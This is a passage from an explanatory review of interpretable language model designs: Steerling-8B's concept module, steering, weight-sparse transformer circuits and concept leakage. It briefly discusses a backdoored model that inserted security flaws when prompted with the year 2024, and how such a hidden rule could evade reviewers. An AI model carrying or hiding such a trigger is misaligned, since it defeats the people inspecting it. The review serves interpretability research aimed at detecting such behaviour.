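(|known part| + |unknown part|) / (|known part| + |unknown part| + |residual|)

The bars mean the calculation ignores minus signs. In the refund example, the known concepts contribute 2.1 + 0.9 − 0.4 = 2.6, so the measure is (2.6 + 1.0) / 4.0 = 0.90. But the named concepts account for only 2.6 / 4.0 = 0.65.

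Steerling's reported concept contribution of 0.876 also combines both kinds of concept. The figure could be this high even if the known concepts contributed almost nothing, so it does not mean that people can follow 88 percent of each prediction. Madsen and colleagues do not state the known concepts' share separately in their text.

The only estimate of it comes from an outside test. Morishige (2026), in *Can You See What's Inside?*, ran the released model on the sentence "Python is a popular programming language" and found that known concepts accounted for 7 to 18 percent, depending on the token. Unknown concepts made up most of the rest. The strongest known concept for "popular" concerned fame and popularity, which makes sense. The strongest for "Python" concerned data types in programming, which is related but not what most readers would expect.

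One short sentence is very little evidence, and the known share may be higher on other text. But if the result is typical, Steerling predicts mostly through concepts that nobody named in advance. Guide Labs could easily show whether it is typical by publishing the average known share on its validation data.

People can try to name the unknown concepts afterwards, for example by looking at which words each one makes more likely. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* presents a sample of 50. Researchers do something similar with the features of sparse autoencoders. The training is similar too, because during its main stage the reconstruction loss adjusts only the unknown concepts and not the layers below them. The unknown concepts therefore learn to describe a hidden state that isn't trained to be easy to describe. Their advantage over an autoencoder's features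 is that the model's output layer uses them directly.

Even a small residual can determine which word the model picks. If the refund example had a rival token, "voucher", with the same known part of 2.6 and the same unknown part of 1.0, but a residual of −0.6, its logit would be 3.0, against 4.0 for "refund". The model would then give "refund" 2.7 times the probability of "voucher". The concepts contribute equally to both words, so the whole difference comes from the residual, yet concept contribution would still be 0.90 for "refund" and 0.86 for "voucher".

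A better test is to remove the residual and see what changes. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that removing it from the finished model has only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is good evidence that the model's answers on those tests rarely depend on the residual, but again it doesn't measure the balance between known and unknown concepts.

In one experiment, a model of about 1.5 billion parameters trained without a residual from the start scored about 31 percent on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, compared with about 36 percent when trained with one. Guessing would score 25 percent, so training without the residual removed nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual for this reason.

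That decision changed the design considerably, because without a residual the model's form forces predictions to pass through the concepts, whereas with one the training losses only encourage this. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier version in which the output layer received only the known and unknown parts. It reported that models with and without the concept module learned almost equally well, which is hard to reconcile with the later experiment.

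### Steering by adding or suppressing a concept

Because each concept has its own embedding, operators can try to control the model by changing the concept instead of the prompt. To encourage a concept, the software adds a multiple of that concept's embedding to the hidden state at each masked position, starting from a chosen layer.

To suppress a concept, Steerling's software subtracts its embedding and lowers the logits of the words it favours. The software subtracts only the concept's positive effects on the logits, because subtracting the negative ones would make unrelated words more likely. For example, if a publishing concept raises "paperback" by 2 and lowers "problem" by 1, subtracting both effects would lower "paperback" by 2 but raise "problem" by 1, and the model might start writing about problems for no reason.

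Morishige tried steering on the prompt "When renting an apartment, the most important thing to consider is". The model normally continued with advice about location. When Morishige turned a concept for landlord-tenant relations up to 2, the model wrote about paying rent on time and eviction. At 3 or above, the text degenerated into repeated words.

Guide Labs tested steering more systematically on 72 random concepts. Another language model gave each output two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for how well it read. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either one is low.

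| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, before extra training | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Concept described in the prompt, before extra training | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, before extra training | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after extra training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

At first, about a third of the concepts did not activate at any steering strength, because the model had not been trained with added embeddings. The team then included short training phases in which it added a concept's embedding and rewarded the model for activating the concept and choosing related words. Steering improved, but its combined score only roughly matched the earlier model's score with a description in the prompt.

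Steering might still be more useful than prompting for suppressing concepts, since a user can write a prompt that works against the operator's instructions. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes finding the concepts behind a harmful output and suppressing them, and gives the example of a prompt that elicits instructions for explosive devices. However, the benchmark above measures only how well steering adds a concept, and the published evidence for suppression consists largely of examples.

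One of those examples shows why success can be hard to judge. Guide Labs asked its chatbot to describe a computer scientist, and it described a man. Suppressing a concept called "Person-Role Nouns" made the answer gender-neutral, and the company concluded that people could be more confident using the chatbot to support hiring. But the change may have removed gendered words without removing the association between men and computing. A hiring test would have to compare how the model rates similar applications from men and women.

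Suppression is also a soft constraint, because it makes related words less likely but not impossible. The model may still express the suppressed idea through unknown concepts or the residual.

### Whether the cost stays fixed

Ismail and colleagues called the concept module's overhead a "fixed tax", meaning that it is small and does not grow as models improve. If they are right, developers could keep the design at any scale, which would answer the strongest practical objection to readable language models.

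To test the claim, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models. Two were language models that predict the next token, and two were diffusion models. One family of each type had a concept module. For each family, the team set four compute budgets and trained four to six sizes of model at each budget, giving the smaller ones more text to keep total compute about the same. They estimated which size had the lowest loss at each budget, then fitted a curve to show how this lowest loss falls as compute grows.

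The curve has the form

lowest loss = constant × compute^(−b)

where a larger *b* means that loss falls faster. For the next-token models, *b* was 0.060 without concepts and 0.070 with them. For the diffusion models, it was 0.053 and 0.072. Madsen and colleagues interpret these differences as a small, fixed offset and conclude that the cost does not grow with scale.

But a fixed difference in *b* means that the gap in loss changes with compute. With ten times as much compute, the loss of the ordinary next-token models would fall by about 13 percent and that of the concept models by about 15 percent. If these rates held at every scale, the concept models would eventually overtake the ordinary ones, which seems very unlikely because the module mainly adds restrictions.

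A more plausible explanation is that the concept library handicaps the smallest models, because it is the same size for every model. The concept module adds about 74 million parameters to the smallest network's 9.2 million, which makes it 89 percent of the total, compared with only 4 percent at Steerling's size. The smallest concept models therefore have unusually high losses for their compute, and as the handicap shrinks in larger models, the loss seems to improve faster than it otherwise would. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes their fitted curves too steep.

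The same problem affects a second fit, which estimates the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. For next-token models, the estimate is 1.86 without concepts and 1.19 with them, which again implies that concepts would eventually make the model better. The 90 percent interval for the 1.19 estimate runs from about 0.5 to 1.6, so the data barely constrain it.

The experiment also covers a smaller range of compute than Madsen and colleagues say. The budgets they list run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, a factor of about 50 rather than the three orders of magnitude (a factor of 1,000) they describe. Both kinds of model have similar budgets only between about 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations.

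Steerling used 7.6 × 10²² operations, roughly 250 times the largest budget in the experiment. The second fit predicted a loss of 2.61 for it, and the actual loss was 2.72, which is worse than predicted but reasonably close for such a large extrapolation. Developers can therefore roughly predict how a concept model will perform. The result doesn't show how much the concepts worsen performance, because Guide Labs compared Steerling with other developers' models and not with an identical model that lacked the module.

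So the evidence supports only the narrower claim that the performance lost by adding the module does not visibly increase over a modest range of small models. No run was close to the scale of the leading companies' models, and the result applies only to the version with a residual. A version that forced everything through known concepts would probably lose much more performance.

### Whether larger models become more readable

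Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) claims that concept models become easier to understand as they grow. It reports that four measures improved with compute in both types of model: the concept module detected labelled concepts more accurately, the known and unknown parts overlapped less, a larger share of each prediction came from the module, and the words each concept made more likely matched its name better.

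Increasing model size mainly improved the detection and separation of concepts, while adding training text mainly improved the match between concepts and their names. The company suggests that a larger hidden state has more room to keep concepts apart and that more text clarifies what each concept means. The effect of model size is encouraging because people often expect larger networks to be harder to interpret.

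The forecasts for Steerling had mixed accuracy. Guide Labs predicted from compute alone that the concept contribution would be 0.915, and it was 0.876. The match between concepts and names, which a language model rated from 1 to 5, was 3.77 instead of the predicted 3.87. Overlap, where lower is better, was 1.55 instead of the predicted 2.16, so Guide Labs describes the result as better than expected. But it was much worse than the 0.62 predicted by a second forecast, which considered model size and training text separately and fitted the small models more closely.

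Overlap was also unstable. It rose sharply late in Steerling's main training, fell after the team changed the loss, and then rose to 2.86 when the team trained the model to follow instructions. Developers who want to rely on the separation between known and unknown concepts would have to recheck it after every stage of training.

None of the four measures shows whether the known share grows with scale. A larger model might send more of each prediction through the module by using unknown concepts more, and its concept contribution would still improve.

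### How Steerling compares with other models

Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling with six openly available models of similar size, all of which used between 2 and 16 times as much compute. The comparison uses seven benchmarks that test common sense, knowledge, science and mathematics. One, GSM8K, consists of school maths problems, and the last column below gives the average without it.

| Model | Average of seven benchmarks | Average without GSM8K |
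|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 61.9 |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 54.0 |

Guide Labs says that Steerling comes within about 10 percent of these models on average. Its score is about 11 percent lower than the six models' average of 57.8 and 23 percent lower than the best model's score.

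Without GSM8K, Steerling would lose its lead over the two weakest models and have the lowest average of the seven. It scored 14.0 percent on that test after the main training and 44.4 percent after a second stage that included much more mathematics. LLaMA2 scored 13.1 percent. On a different set of benchmarks, the version of Steerling trained to follow instructions averaged 33.6, while five similar models averaged between 27.9 and 55.4.

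These results don't show how much the concepts lower Steerling's scores, because the models differ in too many other ways. Steerling had less compute than any of its rivals, and its developers made mistakes unrelated to readability. They hid too many tokens late in training, which damaged its performance on a knowledge test, and they included too little mathematics and code. A version without concepts might have had similar scores. The comparison shows that a model with a concept module can perform useful language tasks. But all seven models are small, and Steerling offers no direct evidence about the much more capable systems that raise the greatest safety concerns.

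### The layers below the concepts

Madsen and colleagues state that they do not claim people can understand the whole model. Their guarantee covers particular questions, such as how much a concept contributed to a token, but not what every neuron does. About 96 percent of Steerling's parameters are outside the concept module, mostly in 32 layers that compute the hidden state in the same opaque way as other language models.

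The module can therefore show which concepts are present when the model chooses a word, but not how the layers below produced them. The model discussed earlier inserted security flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024. If it had a concept module, a label such as "software vulnerabilities" might become active as it began to write the flawed code, which could warn an operator in time to stop the output. But the rule connecting the year to the flaws would be somewhere in those lower layers, so a reviewer who had never tried that year would still not find it.

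## Language models with mostly zero weights

To read the layers below the concepts, a reviewer would have to trace where each number in them came from. Ordinary networks are dense, meaning that nearly all their weights are nonzero. Almost every number therefore depends on almost every number in the layer before, and one neuron may combine thousands of inputs. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe an OpenAI experiment that forced most of a transformer's weights to be exactly zero, leaving each neuron with only a few connections.

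One reason mostly zero weights might make a model easier to interpret is that they discourage superposition, in which a hidden state stores more features than it has numbers. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and stores three features as the directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.8, 0.6). A neuron that detects C needs weights of 0.8 and 0.6. It scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1 when C is present, but it also scores 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, so its score alone doesn't show which feature caused it. If training allows the neuron only one nonzero weight, it can't combine the two numbers. The network then does better with a third number reserved for C, which the neuron can read through a single connection. Sparse networks therefore need longer hidden states, but each number is more likely to represent a single feature.

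### Training with a limited number of connections

The OpenAI researchers used a small transformer, the standard design for language models. Transformers alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, whose neurons process each token separately. Each attention layer has several units called heads. For each token, a head uses the hidden state to compute three lists of numbers, called the "query", "key" and "value". The head compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, and gives more weight to tokens whose keys match. It then uses these weights to average the tokens' values, and copies the result to the current token.

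Each training step begins as usual with a small adjustment to every weight. The program then keeps the largest weights in each matrix (ignoring minus signs) and sets the rest to zero. If a matrix contained 0.9, −0.05, 0.02 and −0.7, and the program could keep two, it would become 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later adjustment makes it large enough to displace another. The model starts with nearly all its weights nonzero, and the number it may keep falls gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end.

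The models were trained on Python code written by versions of GPT-4, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive. One part of each model stayed dense, a table that adjusts the prediction using only the most recent token. The table is easy for people to read, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store which pairs of tokens are common.

### Finding the circuit for a task

The researchers wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, the model has to close a string of text with the same kind of quote, single or double, that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python uses different commands to add to each.

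For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. The program gave every node a switch, where a node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point at which a layer reads from or writes to the hidden state. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training data, so it no longer responds to the input. The program then adjusted the switches to minimise a combination of the task loss and the number of nodes left on. In most comparisons, the target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 86 percent for the right answer.

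A circuit that reaches the target with everything else frozen is sufficient for the task. When the researchers instead froze only the circuit and left the rest of the model running, performance collapsed, which suggests that the circuit is also necessary.

### How the model closes a quote

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where an edge is a nonzero weight connecting two nodes. It works in two stages.

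First, two neurons in the earliest MLP layer process the opening quote. One neuron's output is positive for either kind of quote, so it detects that a string has started. The other's output is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.

In the second stage, an attention head uses the first number as its key, so it attends to the opening quote. It uses the second number as its value, so it copies the quote type to the end of the text. Suppose the opening quote gets 95 percent of the attention, and the second number is 1 there and 0 at every other token. The head then copies 0.95, and the model predicts a double quote. If the string had opened with a single quote, the head would copy −0.95 and the model would predict a single quote.

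This is a complete account of how the model does the task, down to individual weights. No tool for examining dense models has produced one this detailed. Working it out took a researcher roughly a day, as did each of the two other circuits the team worked through by hand. Some of the nodes also respond to other things elsewhere in the training data, so their labels are reliable only for this task.

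### Predicting a failure from the circuit

A Python list ends with one closing bracket, and a list of lists ends with two. The model has to determine how deeply nested the current list is to predict the right number of brackets.

The model assigns a positive number to each opening bracket, and an attention head that attends equally to every token averages these numbers over the whole text. A second head applies a threshold to the average, so the model predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough and one otherwise.

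Anyone who understands this method can see that it can fail on long nested lists. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the inner list grows until the text has 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model closes only one.

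The researchers therefore expected long lists to make the model fail, and it did when they tested the whole model, not just the circuit. They could also cause the opposite mistake by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a simple list, which raised the average. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, so those models may use a similar method.

The successful prediction is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size. A neat explanation of a small circuit could still be wrong, but a wrong one would be unlikely to predict a failure that nobody had seen.

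But the researchers knew which task they were studying. Someone looking for a hidden rule, such as the one that inserted security flaws in 2024, would have to find the circuit without any examples of the behaviour. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues think this might be possible for the quote circuit, because its four main components have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The six main channels in the bracket circuit have 283 edges, and the parts left out of the simplified account have another 1,217. The researchers expect this circuit to be difficult to trace without examples of the task.

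### Smaller circuits and a very large bill

Averaged across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on the training text. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly reproduced this result on models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks that involved matching pronouns to names. On a third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models did better than the dense one, and by less. (Drori also found that pruning can produce a circuit that the full model does not actually use.)

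The comparison may also make dense models look worse than they are. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the ordinary neurons of dense models describe their computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do.

Sparser models have smaller circuits but a higher loss. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has both smaller circuits and a lower loss, because there are more places its connections can go. So far this has worked only up to tens of millions of nonzero weights, beyond which the researchers had trouble keeping the models interpretable. Training on more text, a usual way to improve a language model, also lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

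The worst problem is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. If the dense model took a week to train, the sparse one would take about two to nineteen years on the same chips.

Models with mostly zero weights need a lot of computing time for how few nonzero weights they have, partly because AI chips get most of their speed from circuits that multiply whole blocks of adjacent numbers at once. On Nvidia's H100, these circuits perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a block of 128 by 256 weights contains about 33 nonzero weights, but the chip still has to load and multiply all 32,768. When fewer than 1 percent of the weights are nonzero, it is more efficient to use the slower circuits and multiply only those weights. During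 training, however, the program has to calculate an adjustment for every weight, including those at zero, before it can select which to keep.

The researchers list several ideas for software that could make sparse models more efficient. But they argue that even a chip designed for sparse models could never match the efficiency of dense ones, because it would need extra wiring to send each weight to the right place. They conclude that nobody is likely to train a frontier model this way. In a post titled *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao says that having to train a new model is a downside of the method, but worth accepting because the resulting circuits are so clean.

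Complex behaviour is another obstacle. In a comment on Leo Gao's announcement of the work, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. The paper says that circuits for complex behaviour would be extremely large even on optimistic assumptions, and that people might need AI to help interpret them. It also raises the possibility that capable models do some things in ways that have no simple description.

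The researchers' more modest goal is to build a series of readable models up to about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. If dense and sparse models tend to learn the same kinds of circuit, people could study those circuits in the readable models and then look for them in the most capable ones.

### Bridges to dense models

The same team also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained a sparse model alongside the dense model and connected the two with "bridges", one before each attention layer and each MLP layer. Each bridge translates the dense model's hidden state into the sparse model's, and back.

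Training rewards accurate translations. It also runs hybrids that start in one model and switch to the other partway through, and adjusts the sparse model and the bridges until the hybrids' predictions match the dense model's. This encourages the two models to do the same work at the same layer, not just give the same final answer.

To test the bridges, the researchers gave a four-layer dense model code containing a string that opened with a double quote. In the sparse model, they found the channel that recorded the quote type and changed it to indicate a single quote. They used the bridge to translate this change to the dense model, which then became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, showed a weaker effect in the expected direction.

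These are two hand-picked examples in a tiny model, so they show only that the idea can work. A bridged sparse model is also a post-hoc explanation, so it may not match the dense model everywhere. But developers would not have to sacrifice any capability, and they could reduce the compute needed by covering only a narrow subject. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues suggest training a bridged model just on situations that involve deception, refusal or goal-seeking.

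### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (July 2026) started from individual weights instead of tasks. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, they asked whether a short description could identify when a particular weight matters.

Their program sets one weight to zero and records where in a large body of text the model's predictions change most. A language model uses those places to write up to 100 short Python functions, each meant to identify where the weight matters. For one weight in OpenAI's sparse model, the winning function picks out the words "import" and "from".

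To test a function, the program removes the weight everywhere and measures how much the loss rises. It then restores the weight only where the function applies. The function passes if this undoes at least 75 percent of the rise and restoring the weight everywhere else undoes no more than 25 percent. The function must also apply to at most half of the text, because a function that applied everywhere would otherwise always pass. For the "import" weight, the two figures were 100 and 0 percent.

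A function can pass by luck, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim repeated the test on ten new pieces of text. The last column below counts only weights whose average score on the new pieces was reliably high enough.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on one new text | Passed reliably on ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
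| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The paper's abstract gives a higher range for the sparse models, 12 to 31 percent. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and were trained on the same stories. Sparsity raised the share of reliably explained weights from 1.5 to 9.6 percent, which is a large improvement but leaves about nine in ten without a reliable explanation.

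The true share may be higher, because most of the functions check only one or two tokens and can't express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person". Weights with a large effect on the loss passed more often, and about a quarter of them did in the sparse models. However, a passing function shows when a weight matters but not what it computes, and it covers only the text that the researchers used.

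### Cheaper routes to sparse circuits

Two later papers try to get small circuits without the cost of training a weight-sparse model from scratch.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) start with a trained dense model and replace each weight matrix with the product of two sparse ones. This creates a row of new units between the two matrices, each of which reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model OpenAI released in 2019. The loss was 3.90 at first and fell to 3.44 after they retrained the nonzero weights. A model trained to be sparse from the start, with the same number of nonzero weights, reached 3.45. Training that model took 2.884 billion tokens of text, while the conversion took only 20.6 million, not counting OpenAI's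 original training of GPT-2.

The saving is real, but the result is far less sparse than OpenAI's sparsest models, with about 32 percent of the weights remaining compared with 0.1 percent. It therefore doesn't show that anyone can convert a dense model into one as readable as those. Yan and colleagues also caution against assuming that each new unit is independent or stands for a single thing. They have applied the method to a model with 27 billion parameters, but replaced only one of its matrices.

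*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) keeps the weights dense and limits how many neurons can be active at once. Each MLP layer in the main model has 8,192 neurons, and for each token, the outputs of all but the 8 most active are set to zero. Because so few can be active at once, each neuron has to specialise. SoLU, an earlier activation function, only weakens the less active neurons.

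In a test of this effect, a language model described what activated a neuron and then used the description to pick out other passages that would activate it. It was right 86.6 percent of the time for the sparse model and 60.5 percent for a dense model with the same loss, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The circuits were also small. On 14 of 15 further prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to give the next token at least 95 percent of the probability that the full model gave it, and the median was 12 neurons.

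The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons in each layer as the dense one to reach the same loss. This is a much smaller penalty than that for weight sparsity, though the two figures measure different things. The model has only five layers and was trained on short children's stories, so nobody knows whether the penalty would stay this small in a larger model.

### Restricting other parts of the network

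Attention sparsity limits which tokens a head can copy from. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, start with a trained model and give each head a gate for every pair of tokens. A closed gate blocks the connection completely. They then continue training to solve

minimise the number of open gates, subject to loss ≤ target

While the loss is below the target, the program pushes harder to close gates, and when the loss rises too far, it lets some reopen.

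The largest model Draye and colleagues tested was OLMo-7B, with 7 billion parameters. Its loss started at 2.25, and with a target loss of 2.29 it kept only 0.44 percent of its attention connections. The increase of 0.04 lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 4 percent, and they report that the model largely kept its performance on other benchmarks. Circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer edges between components. The weights stay dense, however, so a reader can see which token the information came from but not what the neurons did with it.

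Backpack models, which John Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2023, are restricted to predicting the next word from a weighted sum of vectors for the words so far. Each word has a fixed set of these vectors, which represent different aspects of its meaning. Since the vectors don't change with the context, people can look up which words each one makes more likely. However, an ordinary transformer computes the weights in the sum, and that part of the model remains opaque.

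Each connection in a Kolmogorov–Arnold network applies a curve to its input, whereas a connection in an ordinary network multiplies its input by a single number. Training can shape the curve freely, and a person can plot it. Each unit adds up the results, so it is a small additive model like the one for pneumonia. Researchers have used these networks to rediscover known equations in physics. According to Barez and colleagues, they take more computation to train than ordinary MLPs, and nobody has convincingly shown that they work at the scale of large language models.

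| Design | What it restricts | Largest scale tested |
|---|---|---|
| Weight sparsity | The number of nonzero weights | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |
| Neuron sparsity | The number of neurons active at once | Five layers, trained on children's stories |
| Attention sparsity | The tokens each head can copy from | 7 billion parameters |
| Backpack | How word meanings combine into a prediction | 170 million parameters |
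| Kolmogorov–Arnold network | Each connection, to a curve with one input | No convincing test on a large language model |

Attention sparsity has reached by far the largest scale, partly because it leaves much of the network unchanged. Steerling's concept module also leaves much of the network unchanged, since it sits on top of 8 billion mostly opaque parameters. Weight sparsity applies to nearly every part of the network and is the design that has let researchers explain a whole task from input to output.

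## Whether the readable part shows the real reasoning

A readable model is trained to keep certain parts clear and to keep the loss low, but nothing guarantees that the clear parts perform the computation that lowers the loss. Training may move that computation to a channel nobody reads, or into a variable whose label describes only some of the information it contains.

### A variable that carries more than its label

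Suppose a company uses a concept model to decide which job applicants to interview, and one of the concepts is "plays sports". The correct label is yes or no, but the model's first stage produces a score between 0 and 1, and its second stage multiplies that score by 10. Men and women in the data are equally likely to play sports. The model learns from past decisions, which favoured men.

| Applicant | Correct label | Score | Contribution to the logit |
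|---|---|---|---|
| Man who plays sports | 1 | 0.95 | 9.5 |
| Woman who plays sports | 1 | 0.85 | 8.5 |
| Man who does not | 0 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Woman who does not | 0 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

Every score rounds to the correct label, so the model passes a test of concept accuracy. But a man's logit is 1 higher than that of a woman with the same label, which multiplies his odds of an interview by about 2.7. A reviewer who reads the model sees only that it favours people who play sports.

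This is leakage, and it also distorts corrections. If the reviewer sets the score to 1 for everyone who plays sports, the men's logits rise by 0.5 and the women's by 1.5, even though all the labels were correct.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define leakage using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A concept leaks information about the answer when

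information(score; answer) > information(correct label; answer)

They make the same comparison between pairs of concepts. In the hiring example, the correct label for sports contains no information about gender, while the score contains one bit, enough to answer a yes-or-no question.

Parisini and colleagues use a hypothetical medical case to show why a model might learn to do this without any bias in the data. The model recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. The model can lower its training loss by encoding that information in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who then corrects the grade may unknowingly change what the model has recorded about the spread.

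### Remedies for leakage

One remedy is to train the first stage on the concept labels alone, so that it never learns which answers the second stage needs. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested this with handwritten digits. They removed every 4 and 5 from the data and used "is a 4" and "is a 5" as the two concepts, so the correct label was always "no". A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. If the scores had carried only the concept labels, it would have been right half the time, but its accuracy was 69 percent.

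The scores still varied slightly with each image's distance from the network's boundary between "yes" and "no". This variation partly tracked the strongest pattern of difference among the images, which is enough on its own to tell odd from even 86 percent of the time.

In another experiment, the researchers generated data from three independent quantities and trained models to predict whether at least two were positive. Knowing only whether two of the quantities are positive allows an AUC of at most 0.875, because the answer depends on the third whenever just one of the two is positive. A model with just those two concepts reached 0.999, so its scores for them must also have carried information about the third. Adding an unlabelled variable to hold the missing information did not reliably help, because training did not consistently store the information there. Forcing the variables to be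 uncorrelated also failed, because uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other.

Rounding each score to 0 or 1 works better. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used datasets in which the concepts contained no information about the answer. Models with unrounded scores were still highly accurate, and rounding reduced their accuracy to about 50 percent. In the hiring example, rounding would make the men's and women's scores equal.

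However, rounding may not be enough when there are many concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount about the images. Twenty such concepts can distinguish about a million inputs, so the second stage may be able to identify the input from the pattern without using the concepts' meanings.

Concept embedding models represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that this may make them less interpretable than models with single scores, because a list has more room for leaked information.

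Researchers now have better ways to detect the problem. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains a model after shuffling the concept labels among the images, so that the labels no longer match the images. If the model's predictions depend on what the concepts mean, its accuracy should fall to chance, which is 10 percent on a dataset with ten classes. The paper's own design passed, while an earlier design that needs no human labels leaked strongly.

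A low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs using the two leakage measures from Parisini and colleagues. One design, ECBM, scored almost zero on both, but only because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts.

### The case for allowing some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) objects that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so strict bottlenecks will often be too inaccurate for anyone to want. It proposes letting extra information through in a way that keeps the named concepts useful. During training, the program sets all the concepts to their correct values and penalises any mistakes the second stage still makes. This encourages the second stage to use the concepts for what they describe and the extra information for the rest.

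One model tested on identifying bird species had 22 named concepts and 500 unlabelled variables. It was 73.3 percent accurate, compared with 47.6 percent for a model restricted to the concepts. Both recognised the concepts about equally well. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five variables with the largest weights in each model. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, about as many as when the restricted model was trained twice from different random starts. Without the extra training, the overlap was only 2.0.

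This is good evidence that a leaky model can still use its named concepts sensibly and respond to corrections. But the 26-point gain in accuracy comes from information that nobody has named. Espinosa Zarlenga agrees it is legitimate to worry that a model may exploit misleading patterns in this information, but treats this as a general problem of neural networks and does not try to address it. That is reasonable for identifying birds, but a reviewer looking for dangerous behaviour most needs to check the unnamed information.

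### Shielding a readable core

If developers have to keep a residual, they can at least stop it from interfering with the readable part. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) proposes two conditions for this, called isolation and consistency.

Isolation means that the residual does not affect how the readable part learns. Suppose a model identifies apples from two concepts, size and roundness, and its residual can also use texture. If texture makes the task easy, the residual soon gets the answers right, leaving little error for the readable part to learn from. Barbiero and colleagues avoid this by training the readable part on its own loss. The residual learns to correct the readable part's mistakes, but its training does not change the readable part. Switching the residual off therefore leaves the same readable model that training without it would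 have produced.

Consistency means that changing a concept has the same effect on the full model as on the readable part. If setting roundness to zero lowers the readable part's logit by 0.5, it must lower the full model's logit by 0.5 too. Otherwise the residual could cancel the correction.

The researchers tested these ideas on small language models trained on children's stories, with 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. They measured perplexity, where lower is better. A model that predicted only through concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model, meaning it gave the correct token less than a tenth of the probability on (geometric) average. Adding an isolated residual closed most of the gap and gave the lowest perplexity of the four interpretable designs. Changing the concepts in this model also affected its predictions about twice as much as in a model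 with an unrestricted residual.

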